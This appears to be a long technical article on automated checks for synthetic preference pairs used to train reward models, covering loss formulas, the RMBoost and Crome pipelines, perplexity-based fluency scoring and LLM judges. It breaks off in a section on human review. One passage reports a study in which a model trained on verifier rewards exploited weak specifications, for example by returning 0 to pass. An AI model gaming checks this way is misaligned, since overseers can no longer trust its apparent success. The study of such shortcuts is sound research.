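# Automated quality checks on synthetic preference pairs for reward models, and what they miss

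## What a synthetic preference pair claims about its two responses

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it to score better responses higher than worse ones, then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-N selection, they generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train another language model to write responses that score well. Both uses pass on the reward model's errors. For example, if long answers score higher than they deserve, selection and training will both produce long answers.

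Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (the better one) and the other rejected. Collecting these labels from people is slow and expensive, so many dataset builders now create synthetic pairs, in which language models write the responses, the labels or both. There are too many synthetic pairs for people to read more than a sample, so builders screen the rest automatically. They may compute a fluency score, which estimates how well formed a text is, regardless of whether it is true or useful. They may also prompt another language model, known as a judge, to pass or fail each pair, or compare the label with the scores of an existing reward model. The usefulness of these checks depends on what must be true of a pair for a reward model to learn the right thing from it, which depends on how training uses the pair.

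### How one pair moves a reward model

Suppose a user asks how long it takes to hard-boil an egg. The chosen response, A, is "Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." The rejected response, B, is identical except that it gives three minutes.

The usual training method rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, the probability that A is the better response is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled outcome:

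loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, and the label correctly prefers A. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. A training step raises A's score and lowers B's, with an update proportional to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the label wrongly prefers B, the difference becomes −0.8, the loss rises to 1.17, and the update is in the wrong direction and more than twice as large, at 0.69. The gap between the effects of correct and wrong labels widens as the reward model gets better. With a score difference of 3 in A's favour, a correct label gives an update of about 0.05 and a wrong one about 0.95, roughly twenty times as much. Wrong labels therefore have the largest effect on pairs that the reward model had confidently ranked correctly.

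The formula also contains only the two scores, with no term for why A is better. If B had been shorter as well as wrong, the reward model could have lowered its loss just as well by giving longer responses higher scores. A property like this, which correlates with the label in the data but doesn't make a response better, is called a spurious feature.

### Three ways to make the pair

The simplest recipe is to sample responses first and label them afterwards. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the builder samples two responses to a prompt, from one model or two, and a strong language model picks the better one. A variant called West-of-N scores a pool of responses with an existing reward model and pairs the best with the worst. Another, ALMoST, samples from a stronger and a weaker model and assumes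 that the stronger one wrote the better response.

The label is the weak point of a synthetic preference pair. Shen and colleagues express the damage as a re-weighting factor, which is the probability of a labelled pair in the synthetic data divided by its probability in human-labelled data. A factor of 1 for every pair would mean no distortion. As an invented example, if people prefer A to B 99 times in 100 and the judge reverses one label in ten, the label "B is better" appears with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108 in the synthetic data and 0.01 in the human data, so the factor is 10.8. Shen and colleagues conclude that training on such data optimises a very biased objective. The factor overstates the damage, because its denominator is tiny and the share of wrong labels stays close to the judge's error rate. Still, a wrong label affects training most when the pair is as clear-cut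 as this one.

RMBoost avoids the judging step by choosing the label first. The builder samples one response and decides whether the second should be better or worse. The language model then sees the first response and writes the second, following an instruction that lists aspects such as helpfulness, relevance and coherence. In the worked example, it is given a short summary and writes a version with worse coverage and accuracy. An earlier method, RLCD, also took the label from the prompt, but it generated the two responses separately under contrasting instructions, typically about a single aspect. The RMBoost experiments used PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, which are now outdated, but the practice of choosing the label before writing the second response is still in use.

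Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this method trains the reward model on somewhat different mistakes from those it will have to score, because a response that a model has deliberately made worse differs from the responses the same model writes when it answers normally. They argue that this mismatch does less harm than the label errors it replaces, and they report re-weighting factors closer to 1 than those of the rival methods.

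The full factor for RMBoost includes the probability that people would agree with the pre-set label, given the two generated responses. Shen and colleagues cancel this term on the ground that every pair can be shown in both orders, which makes the two label values equally frequent. Swapping the order balances the labels over the whole dataset but doesn't change whether people would agree with the label on a particular pair. The cancellation is harmless only where the model followed the instruction and wrote a worse (or better) response, which is what a builder would want to check. Shen and colleagues allow for such a check by suggesting ordinary AI labelling as an optional final filter.

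A counterfactual edit is a narrower rewrite, in which the rewriting model changes one quality of an existing response, such as its accuracy, and leaves everything else as it was. The egg pair above is an example. If the two texts differ only in the time, the reward model can lower its loss on that pair only by using the time to score them. Such a pair gives the reward model a much more precise signal than "A is better overall", but it is much harder for the rewriting model to produce.

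### Crome as a running case

Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling) builds a training set around such edits. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, a team based largely at Google DeepMind, released it in June 2025 in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They revised the details for the version that appeared under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

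The source data is UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. For each prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash receives the question and both responses and names five mutually exclusive qualities that matter for answering it, with importance scores that add up to 1. The list has to vary by prompt because a feature such as formatting is spurious in most conversations but part of the task when a user has asked for a table. A further prompt breaks each quality into five elements that raise or lower it.

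The model then upgrades the rejected response on each of the five qualities, one at a time, and degrades the chosen response in the same way. Each edited response is paired with its original: the upgrade is better than the rejected response, and the chosen response is better than its degraded copy. One original pair thus yields ten new ones. In the 2026 version, Srivastava and colleagues put the cost of generating 600,000 responses at about 120 US dollars, or a fiftieth of a cent each, compared with 300 dollars of computing time to train a baseline reward model. At that price, checking the pairs limits production more than generating them does.

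Edits teach a reward model what to respond to. To teach it what to ignore, Crome adds tie-labelled pairs, in which the two responses count as equally good. The method is to take two answers to one question and attach them to an unrelated one. In a printed example, two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, stand under a question about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for serial connections. Neither answer is any use there, so their length and polish should make no difference to the score. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

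tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

It is lowest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69, and climbs to 0.77 at a difference of 0.8 and to 1.55 at a difference of 3. (Anyone implementing Crome should know that both versions print the combined loss with a minus sign in front of this term. Taken literally, that would drive tied responses apart. The surrounding text makes plain that the aim is a difference near zero.)

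Srivastava and colleagues also tried to make ties by paraphrasing a response, and by rewriting the worse response until its content matched the better one. Either kind of rewriting can change what it was meant to preserve. Swapping the question cannot introduce that error because it leaves both responses unchanged, but it assumes that they are equally useless under the new question. This will usually hold, though a polite refusal or a request for clarification fits almost any question better than an essay on an unrelated topic does.

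The last stage is verification and filtering. A language model passes or fails the edits, and a confidence filter removes pairs whose label already matches an existing reward model's prediction. Srivastava and colleagues put the number of tie-labelled pairs entering this stage at roughly the size of the original dataset in the 2025 version, and at ten times the original's size in the 2026 version. In both versions, the final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original, including the original pairs. On the 2026 figures, about one synthetic pair in eight survives. Neither version reports how many pairs each check removed.

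The appendix mentions fluency in one sentence: "Further checks (e.g., automated fluency scoring) verify pair validity." The 2026 version repeats the sentence, and neither version gives a metric, a threshold or a pass rate. The score could have come from perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model), a trained classifier or a judge, though none of the prompts printed with the 2025 version asks a judge about fluency. Read strictly, the "e.g." leaves open whether fluency scoring was a fixed part of the pipeline. Elsewhere in the 2026 version, Srivastava and colleagues run a control experiment with edits built around five "commonly spurious attributes", including fluency, emoji and length. The two uses of fluency are compatible, since a builder can require both texts to be readable without wanting the reward model to favour the more fluent one. But the builder has to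 keep the two uses separate, and the appendix sentence doesn't show whether Crome did.

### Five claims, and the checks that bear on them

Anyone who adds an edited pair to a training set makes several claims about it. The egg pair shows how each claim can be false.

| Claim | How the egg pair could break it | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts are well formed | B reads "Three minute in boil water" | Fluency score |
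| The label points the right way | The "degraded" response gives eleven minutes, which is just as good | Label check: is the chosen response really the better one? |
| The edit hit its target | An edit meant to lower accuracy keeps the right time and drops the cooling step | Isolation check: did the intended quality change? |
| Nothing else changed | B gives the wrong time, and is also curt and half as long | Isolation check: did anything besides the intended quality change? |
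| Across the whole set, no irrelevant feature goes with the label | Rejected responses are shorter than chosen ones in most pairs | Audit of the dataset as a whole |

Not every pair makes all five claims. When a builder samples two responses and has a judge label them, the third and fourth claims don't apply because nothing was edited. An RMBoost pair makes the third claim only loosely, because the instruction named some aspects, and hardly makes the fourth, because the model could change several things at once. For a pair labelled as a tie, the second claim becomes "neither response is better". Counterfactual edits provide the most specific training signal, but they also depend on the most claims being true.

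One of these claims can also be true when another is false. Suppose an upgrade for conciseness halves a long answer but drops a safety warning. The new text is more concise, as intended, and Crome's scheme labels it better than the original, but it may well not be. Conversely, the label can be right when the edit misses its target. In the third row of the table, the answer without the cooling step is a little worse, so the label is right, but the pair teaches nothing about accuracy. A judge that checks only which response is better would pass it.

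The fourth claim can rarely be strictly true. Srivastava and colleagues accept that some spurious features change along with the quality being edited, as length does when an answer is made clearer. In the limitations of the 2025 version, they write that perfect isolation is hard to ensure and that imperfect edits "can introduce noise". Noise is the milder problem, because unwanted changes in all directions would largely average out over several hundred thousand pairs. Changes that share a direction add up and give the reward model a new spurious feature to learn from.

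Crome's design can cancel out some side effects of editing and reinforce others. The edited text is the chosen response in an upgrade pair and the rejected one in a degradation pair. Any phrasing Gemini adds to everything it rewrites will therefore appear about equally often in chosen and rejected responses, at least before filtering, and won't predict which response is chosen. But if upgrades for completeness or clarity tend to add words and the matching degradations tend to remove them, the longer text is chosen in both kinds of pair. Edits for conciseness have the opposite effect, but conciseness is at most one in five of the qualities edited. Crome counters this possible length bias by reusing the same edited pairs as ties under unrelated questions, where the longer response is not preferred.

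Checking pairs one at a time cannot reveal the problem with length. A judge comparing a 200-word response with a 215-word upgrade can reasonably find that nothing else important changed, and that finding can be correct for every pair in the dataset. But if the upgrade is longer in nine pairs out of ten, a rule that always picks the longer response is right on 90% of them. The fifth claim is about the distribution, so testing it requires counting over the whole dataset.

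The confidence filter has no row in the table because it tests none of the five claims. It measures how closely an existing reward model's scores match a label. A poor match may mean that the pair is hard and instructive, or that the label is wrong.

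## Scoring fluency: how it is done and what a pass shows

Of the five claims implied by an edited pair, the easiest to check is that both texts are well formed. The check scores each text separately and needs no label, so a builder can run it as soon as the rewriting model returns its output. The fluency scoring in Crome is unspecified and could have been any of at least four procedures: the perplexity of a text, the change in a model's loss from original to edit, a grammar classifier's output, or a judge's rating of naturalness. These procedures respond to different faults, but a false sentence can pass any of them as easily as a true one.

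### Four ways to score a text

A language model works through a text from left to right, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To score a finished text, a builder takes the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens actually there. Perplexity turns them into one number. For a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

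*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) applies this formula to the output of its system, iFlip, which rewrites a text until a classifier changes its prediction. The reference model, which supplies the probabilities, is GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019.

For example, if each word is one token, a model might assign the words of "Boil for ten minutes" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, which average 1.21. Exponentiating the average gives a perplexity of 3.34, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.3 equally likely tokens. If the words are scrambled to "Boil ten for minutes" and the probabilities fall to 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02, the perplexity is 31.6, more than nine times as high.

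The average inside the formula, 1.21 in the example, is the model's loss on the text. When a response is an edit of another one, a builder can divide the loss after the edit by the loss before it. A ratio of 1 means the edit left the text as predictable as it was, and a higher ratio means the edit made it less predictable. Using a ratio largely cancels out the effects of topic and style. For example, a paragraph full of part numbers has a high loss both before and after a careful edit.

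Figures from *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) show why this helps. Tokpo and Calders changed the gender of the people mentioned in three English corpora and scored the results with GPT-2. Before any edit, average perplexity was 33 for case facts from the European Court of Human Rights, 41 for biographies and 70 for online comments. Swapping words with a dictionary raised it by 2%, 6% and 10% respectively. Some of the errors were conspicuous. For example, when the method changed a woman to a man, it also changed her "Bachelor and Masters" degrees to "Spinster and Mistresses". Comparing the edited texts with the originals reveals the damage, but in the raw scores the much larger difference between court records and online comments would hide it.

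Comparing an edit with its original also misses any faults they share, since an equally garbled edit of a garbled text has a loss ratio of 1. The ratio also depends on the original's loss. A rise of 0.3 gives a ratio of 1.1 if the original's loss was 3.0 and 1.3 if it was 1.0, although perplexity rises by 35% in both cases. Subtracting the original's loss from the edit's avoids this second problem.

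Grammar classifiers learn from sentences that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and they don't use the probability of the text. A common English source is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which has about 10,600 example sentences from linguistics publications. To score a response, a builder splits it into sentences and takes their average or lowest probability of being acceptable. Rare words and surprising facts should affect this score less than they affect perplexity. But the training sentences are short and complete, so headings, list items and lines of code are unlike anything the classifier has learned from.

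A builder can also prompt a judge to rate how natural a text is, or to pick the more natural of two texts. The builder can instruct the judge to accept code or dialect and to look for particular faults, which no other method allows. Using a judge is also the most expensive option, and the result depends on the wording of the prompt.

### One word for different measurements

*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) and iFlip share two authors but measure fluency differently. *LLMCheckup* presents a tool that lets users question a language model about its behaviour. One of the tool's functions rewrites an input while preserving its meaning. A sentence-embedding model turns the original and the rewrite into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), and the paper uses the similarity of the two vectors as the fluency score. Rewritten evidence passages from a fact-checking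 dataset score 0.94 to 0.96, and rewritten commonsense questions score 0.73 to 0.76. iFlip also compares the embeddings of original and rewrite, but it uses the result to measure minimality, meaning how little the edit changed, and uses GPT-2 perplexity to measure fluency.

Similarity and perplexity can rank the same responses in opposite orders. A badly written response that the model returns unchanged has a similarity of 1, while a clean rewrite in new words has a lower similarity and may well have a better perplexity. If a dataset's documentation reports an average fluency of 0.95, the texts may be well formed, or the rewriting model may have hardly changed them. The figure is of no use to someone judging the dataset unless the documentation names the metric.

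### What the check catches, and why it should come early

At this stage, a builder wants to remove garbled text, broken syntax, responses that stop in the middle, and leftovers from the prompt. Perplexity is best at detecting the first two, provided the damage is extensive. It can easily miss a single garbled token. Replacing a token of probability 0.5 with one of probability one in a million raises the perplexity of a 200-token response by only 7%, but it nearly quadruples the perplexity of a ten-token window. It therefore makes sense to score a response in short windows and record the worst one. Tokpo and Calders check individual tokens, using one model to flag each token that is improbable in its context and another to replace it with something more plausible.

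Perplexity is a poor test for a response that breaks off, because it is computed only over the tokens present, and everything before the break may be perfectly predictable. A builder can include the probability that the text ends at that point, but in a long response this is again one term among hundreds. A rule that checks the last few characters works better. Perplexity is also poor at detecting leftover prompt text, which is mostly good English. "Here is the improved version of the response" will not worsen the score, though it has no place in a training example. A list of known phrases catches much of this leftover text, and a judge with the right instructions can catch more. In practice, a fluency check that covers all four faults will combine a windowed perplexity score with a few rules, and perhaps a judge for doubtful cases.

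Most fluency scoring takes little compute. A small reference model can score a whole response in one pass, while a judge is usually a much larger model that also has to write out a verdict. With 600,000 generated responses, as in Crome, it makes sense to check fluency first and run the checks that need more compute only on the responses that pass.

Another reason to score fluency early is that garbled text can pass the later checks. If a model is told to make an answer less accurate and returns gibberish, a judge asked to confirm the label will correctly prefer the original, and the pair will stay in the dataset.

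### A false answer with almost the same score

Suppose a correct answer of 200 tokens has a perplexity of 20. An edit replaces one true token, to which the reference model gave a probability of 0.5, with a false one at 0.05. If the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same, the sum of the negative logarithms rises by log(0.5/0.05) = log 10 = 2.303. The loss is the average over 200 tokens, so it rises by only 0.0115, and the ratio of the new loss to the old is 1.004. Perplexity is multiplied by exp(0.0115) = 1.0116, which raises it from 20 to 20.23, or about 1.2%.

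A threshold would have to lie between perplexities of 20.00 and 20.23 to separate the two answers. Perplexity varies by far more than that between correct answers to different questions, and even between correct wordings of the same answer. Swapping a common word for a rarer synonym can also cut a token's probability to a tenth, and about sixty such replacements would double the perplexity. When a misconception is widespread or the true figure is unusual, the false token can be more probable than the true one, and the false answer then gets the better score.

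Shorter texts don't solve the problem. In a four-token answer, the same replacement would raise perplexity by 78%, which is easy to detect, but an unusual true word would raise it just as much. Grammar classifiers and naturalness ratings also miss the error, because "three minutes" is as grammatical and natural as "ten minutes".

This limit is most severe for the most valuable pairs. A good counterfactual edit to accuracy changes the facts without otherwise changing the writing, so the better the edit, the smaller the difference a fluency score can detect.

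In the iFlip results, a method's fluency, measured by perplexity, did not reliably indicate how often its edits succeeded. The task was to rewrite a text so that a classifier would assign it to a different category. On news articles, with Llama 3.3 70B doing the rewriting, the most successful version of iFlip changed the classifier's prediction in 97.5% of cases and had an average perplexity of 66. A rival method, Causal What-Ifs, succeeded in 64% of cases and had a perplexity of 44. A builder who chose the method with lower perplexity would get the one that fails more than a third of the time. On film reviews with a smaller model, however, the version of iFlip with the highest success rate (98.5%) also had the lowest perplexity of all the methods compared.

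### Bad text with a good score

Repetition lowers perplexity because the reference model assigns a high probability to each token of a passage that has already appeared in the context. Suppose the rewriting model gets stuck and produces the same 50-token passage four times. If the average loss per token is 3.0 on the first copy (a perplexity of 20) and 0.2 on the repeats, the average over the whole text is 0.9 and the perplexity is 2.5. A filter that removes only responses with high perplexity will keep this one, and its score will be among the best in the dataset. The remedy is to flag very low perplexity too, or to count repeated phrases directly.

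Generic text benefits in the same way. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation via Perspective Transition for Open-Domain Dialogues*, Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) generated extra replies to posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. They scored each reply by its perplexity given the post, using a dialogue model trained on a large number of conversations. They expected that the replies which passed might still include bland ones that would suit almost any post, so they added a second score, the backward perplexity, which is the perplexity of the post given the reply. One of their posts reads, in translation, "I am sleepless because of coughing", and one of the generated replies is "Have you seen the doctor already?" A model can predict from that reply that the post was about an illness. A reply of "I see" would give it almost no information about the post, so the backward perplexity would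 be high. For each post, Ou and colleagues kept the replies with the lowest backward perplexity.

A builder can apply the same idea to preference pairs by measuring how well a response predicts its prompt. This should lower the scores of stock answers and polite filler. It would also lower the score of a short correct answer such as "Yes", so it is better suited to ranking responses of similar length than to setting a fixed minimum score.

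### Good text with a bad score

Perplexity measures how closely a text resembles the reference model's training data, so an unusual text can score high without being faulty. In Tokpo and Calders' data, the online comments scored more than twice as high as the court records before any editing. Tables can score even higher, because their cells often hold figures that no model could predict from the surrounding text. Code is also likely to score high under a reference model trained mainly on web prose, though a model trained on programs may give code a lower score than ordinary English. For tables and code, format-specific checks are easier and stricter. A parser can test whether code is valid, and a short script can test whether every row of a table has the same number of columns.

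Dialects and second-language English face a similar penalty. "He don't know nothing about it" follows the rules of many English dialects, but a grammar classifier trained on judgements about standard English tends to mark it as an error, and a reference model trained on fewer examples of the construction will give it a lower probability. "Boil egg for ten minutes", a typical sentence from a writer whose first language has no articles, can also score lower, though it is clear and gives the right time. The size of the penalty depends on the model and the dialect. A builder can measure it by asking speakers to write their own versions of a set of standard-English answers and comparing the scores. If a filter removes these texts at a higher rate, it changes which pairs remain, as discussed in a separate section below.

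Scores also depend on length. The first few tokens of a response are hard to predict because they have little context, and they make up a larger share of the average in a short response. Suppose the loss is 5 on each of the first ten tokens and 2.5 on every token after that. A 20-token answer then has a perplexity of 43 and a 200-token answer has a perplexity of 14, although they are equally predictable at every position they share. Giving the reference model the user's question as context reduces the difference, because it makes the first words of an answer easier to predict. It also changes what the score measures, since a well-formed answer to a different question will now score badly.

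Finally, perplexities from different reference models are not comparable, even if the models are equally good, because models split text into tokens in different ways. If the negative log probabilities of a response's tokens add up to 600, the perplexity is 20 for a model that splits the response into 200 tokens and 12 for one that splits it into 240. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. But a model also assigns high probabilities to text it has written itself, and dividing by characters doesn't correct for that. If the rewriting model is also the reference model, its edits will therefore score as very fluent.

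### How well judges rate naturalness

A judge avoids some of these problems, because its prompt can explain that the text includes a table. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested in seven languages whether judges' ratings match people's. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of model-written responses and, for each pair, chose the more human-like response or called a tie. They also compared the responses on relevance, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve language models then judged the same pairs.

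Mikhailov and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible verdicts (A, B or tie). The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge was right when it gave that verdict with how often it gave that verdict when people did. Because the three scores count equally, a judge can't do well by giving the most common verdict every time. The table compares the best judge in each language with that strategy. The last column shows length bias, which is how often the twelve judges, on average, picked the longer response as more natural, minus how often people did, in percentage points.

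| Language | Pairs | Best judge on naturalness | Macro-F1 | Commonest verdict every time | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | GPT-5 | 41.1 | 21.1 | +14.4 |
| French | 103 | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 48.8 | +12.6 |
| Hindi | 200 | DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0 | 23.4 | −8.3 |
| Norwegian | 174 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.5 | 21.4 | +15.0 |
| Spanish | 86 | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5 | 25.7 | +8.6 |
| Urdu | 200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.5 | 21.2 | +9.5 |
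| Yoruba | 200 | GPT-4o-mini | 47.0 | 26.4 | −6.2 |

The five strongest judges did worse on naturalness than on any other criterion. Averaged over languages, the best of them reached 40.2, compared with 58.5 for relevance and 53.2 for truthfulness. A different judge came top in each of the seven languages, and no language had the same top judge under all three prompts that Mikhailov and colleagues tried. These differences look more like chance than real strengths in particular languages. Picking the best of twelve judges on the same pairs used to score them also inflates the winner's score, especially in Spanish, which had only 86 pairs. A builder therefore can't use this table to choose a judge.

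The differences between languages need similar caution. French annotators called 95% of the naturalness comparisons a tie, while Hindi annotators did so for only 2.5%. Judges rarely choose a tie, so they were bound to do badly in French, and the task was much easier in Hindi. The French annotators may have found the responses equally natural, or they may have used the tie option differently. One person labelled each pair and another then reviewed it, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed independently. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to language alone.

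Even so, the judges made some of the same errors. On naturalness, the five strongest judges agreed with one another much more than with the human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 among the judges and 0.24 between judges and annotators. In 11% of comparisons, all five judges gave the same verdict and the annotators gave another, so a majority vote among the judges can't correct these errors.

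To measure position bias, Mikhailov and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted +1 for a verdict in favour of the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie. The average for naturalness was +0.06, the lowest of the five criteria, against +0.20 for relevance. But only 65.5% of the naturalness verdicts stayed the same when the order changed. The judge chose whichever response came first in 13% of cases and whichever came second in 9%, and these errors largely cancel in the average. A builder who uses comparisons should therefore run each one in both orders and discard verdicts that don't agree.

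Length bias has a consistent direction in five of the seven languages. Over all seven, judges preferred the longer response on naturalness in 65.9% of comparisons and people in 59.4%, a difference of 6.5 points, the largest for any criterion. Longer responses also differ in content, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of length. Even so, if a naturalness rating decides which pairs stay in a dataset, longer responses will have a larger advantage than people would have given them.

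Judges also gave responses from their own model family higher naturalness scores than people and unrelated judges did, by an average of 5.3 points. Llama 3.3 70B, however, scored its own responses slightly lower. It is still safer not to use the model that wrote the edits to score their naturalness.

These results come from a harder task than fluency filtering. Both responses in each pair came from capable models, and most were presumably well formed, so the annotators were comparing small differences in style. A judge that does badly at this may still recognise a response that stops in the middle of a word. All twelve judges also date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results are a good reason to use judges at this stage only to pass or fail one text at a time on named faults, and not to rank responses by how natural they sound.

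### Pairs with no text to score

Some synthetic pairs never exist as text. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) describes LENS, a method that generates new pairs as embeddings. It starts with a small set of ordinary preference pairs (1,000 in the experiments) and takes the vector a language model computes for each response. A small neural network compresses each vector (to 16 numbers in practice), adds random noise and expands the result into a new vector of the original size. A reward model that takes vectors as input can train on these directly. Tao and colleagues report that this is 18 times faster than generating text, with a generator of half a million parameters, and that the resulting reward models do better than those trained on synthetic text.

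No fluency metric applies to the new points LENS generates, and nobody can read them. The nearest equivalent is a selection step that keeps the points with the highest likelihood under the distribution LENS has learned. Like perplexity, this favours typical samples and does not show whether they are right.

In place of inspection, Tao and colleagues offer a proof. It considers the best possible reward model of the kind they use and shows that, with high probability, the score difference in a synthetic pair is at least

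(difference in the original pair) − (a term that grows with the noise) − (a term that grows with the reconstruction error)

If the original responses were far apart and the other terms are small, the pair keeps its order. If the original difference was 0.2 and the two terms add up to 0.5, the bound is −0.3, and the pair may have been reversed. A person or a judge could find such a pair if it were text, but here the builder has to rely on the bound and on the original labels being correct.

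### Setting the threshold and recording the gap

A single threshold for a whole dataset is much stricter for some kinds of text than for others. With a limit of 60, the average court record and the average biography in Tokpo and Calders' data would pass comfortably, while the average online comment would fail even unedited. It is better to group the responses by format, length and language or dialect, as far as these are known, and set a limit for each group.

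For each group, a builder can score several hundred responses that people have read and found sound, then set the upper limit at the 98th percentile of those scores. Each group then loses about 2% of its sound text, whatever its typical score. A lower limit at the 2nd percentile flags responses that may contain repetition or stock phrases, which someone should read before deleting any.

The next step is to test the limit on text known to be bad. Ou and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated real replies from replies they had swapped at random between posts. Swapped replies are still well formed, so their threshold distinguishes relevant replies from irrelevant ones. A fluency test needs ill-formed examples, which a builder can make from copies of the sound responses by shuffling the words of a sentence, cutting the text off, or pasting in a piece of the rewriting prompt. If the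 limit catches few of the damaged copies in some group, that group needs a different check, because moving the limit to catch more of them will start to remove sound text as well.

Two responses can both pass and still differ in fluency. Suppose the limit is 60, the chosen response has a perplexity of 25 and the rejected one 40. In one pair this is harmless. If most pairs look like this, predictability becomes a spurious feature. A dataset that stores only "pass" for each text contains no trace of the problem. The builder should therefore store both scores and, for each pair, the fluency gap:

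gap = loss on the rejected response − loss on the chosen response

In this example the gap is log(40/25) = 0.47. If fluency is unrelated to the label, the gaps should be positive about as often as negative.

The gap can also reveal edits that changed too much. Replacing one fact in the 200-token answer above produced a gap of 0.0115. To reach 0.47 in a text of that length, about forty tokens would have to become ten times less probable. If a pair is meant to differ in a single fact but has a gap that large, the edit almost certainly changed other things too.

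The gap should be recorded separately for upgrades and degradations. Editing can make a text more predictable. The full FairFlow method lowered the average perplexity of online comments from 70 to 64 and of biographies from 41 to 40. People wrote those originals, and the effect may be smaller when a model wrote them. Smoother edits make the gap positive in upgrade pairs and negative in degradation pairs. If the average gap is 0.1 in the upgrades and −0.1 in equally many degradations, the average over the whole dataset is zero, and it stays at zero only as long as later filters remove the two kinds of pair at the same rate.

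## Checking that the preference label is right

A pair can pass every fluency check and still have its label reversed. Builders can check the label by comparing the responses with ground truth, asking people, using an LLM judge, using an existing reward model's scores, or looking for agreement among several models. The earlier methods in this list generally give stronger evidence, but they are too narrow or too expensive for most pairs, so large datasets rely mainly on the later ones.

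### Ground truth

Some prompts have answers that a program can test. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes using such prompts to build preference data for a language model. Several models answered maths problems with known solutions, and NVIDIA paired a response that had the right answer with one that didn't. For instructions such as "answer in three paragraphs", a Python program checked whether the response complied. Unit tests can check code by running it on inputs with known correct outputs.

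Each of these tests checks one property of a response. A correct final number can follow a nonsensical derivation, and code can pass all its tests and still fail on an input they don't cover. The label is right only if the tested property decides which response is better. If both responses pass or both fail, the test provides no label. A reference answer for the egg question would show that "three minutes" is wrong, but it couldn't rank two responses that both give ten. NVIDIA notes that most prompts have no objective answer to test against.

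Reference answers can also be wrong. NVIDIA found errors in 13 of the 30 reference answers for reasoning, maths and coding in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. If a builder uses a wrong reference to label pairs, every correct response to that prompt is rejected. Careless matching can also reject correct responses. For example, a program may mark "1/2" as a mistake because the reference answer is written as "0.5".

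Formal verification is the strictest test of code. In Dafny, a programming language designed for it, a developer writes a specification of what a program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every possible input. Even if the proof succeeds, the specification may not express what the user wanted.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs, with a reward based on whether the programs compiled and verified. The reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan read the logged outputs for five of these tasks and found that the model was exploiting weak specifications, a case of what Tan calls "a correct but misaligned reward". One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be zero or more, and the model's program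 passed by returning 0. In another task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the rise came from such shortcuts. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications in a larger collection for difficulty, faithfulness to the written task and leakage of the solution, and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new training run on these tasks, held-out reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7%. The gap between the two runs partly reflects harder tasks and a different output format, so it can't confidently be attributed to weak specifications alone.

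Tan's experiments used the verifier's result as a reward for reinforcement learning, but the same specifications would also produce wrong preference labels. A builder who pairs verified programs with unverified ones would label the program that returns 0 as better than a serious attempt at the packing algorithm with a small gap in its proof. The builder therefore needs to check the specification too, and in Tan's case that check was a judge's opinion. But the builder only needs to check the specification once per task, and can then use it to label any number of responses.

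### Human review

People can compare responses that no program can test, and researchers usually measure the other checks against human verdicts, but those verdicts are less consistent than this use might suggest. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) generated pairs of customer-service conversations in which an AI agent handled the same task twice. They told the agent to perform well, acceptably or badly on one criterion (friendliness, clarity or resolving the problem), at a different level in each conversation. The label came from these instructions, much as in RMBoost. Six people, in two panels of three, then compared 150 of these pairs without seeing the instructions.

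All three panel members agreed on only 51% of pairs. On average, any two members agreed 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35.

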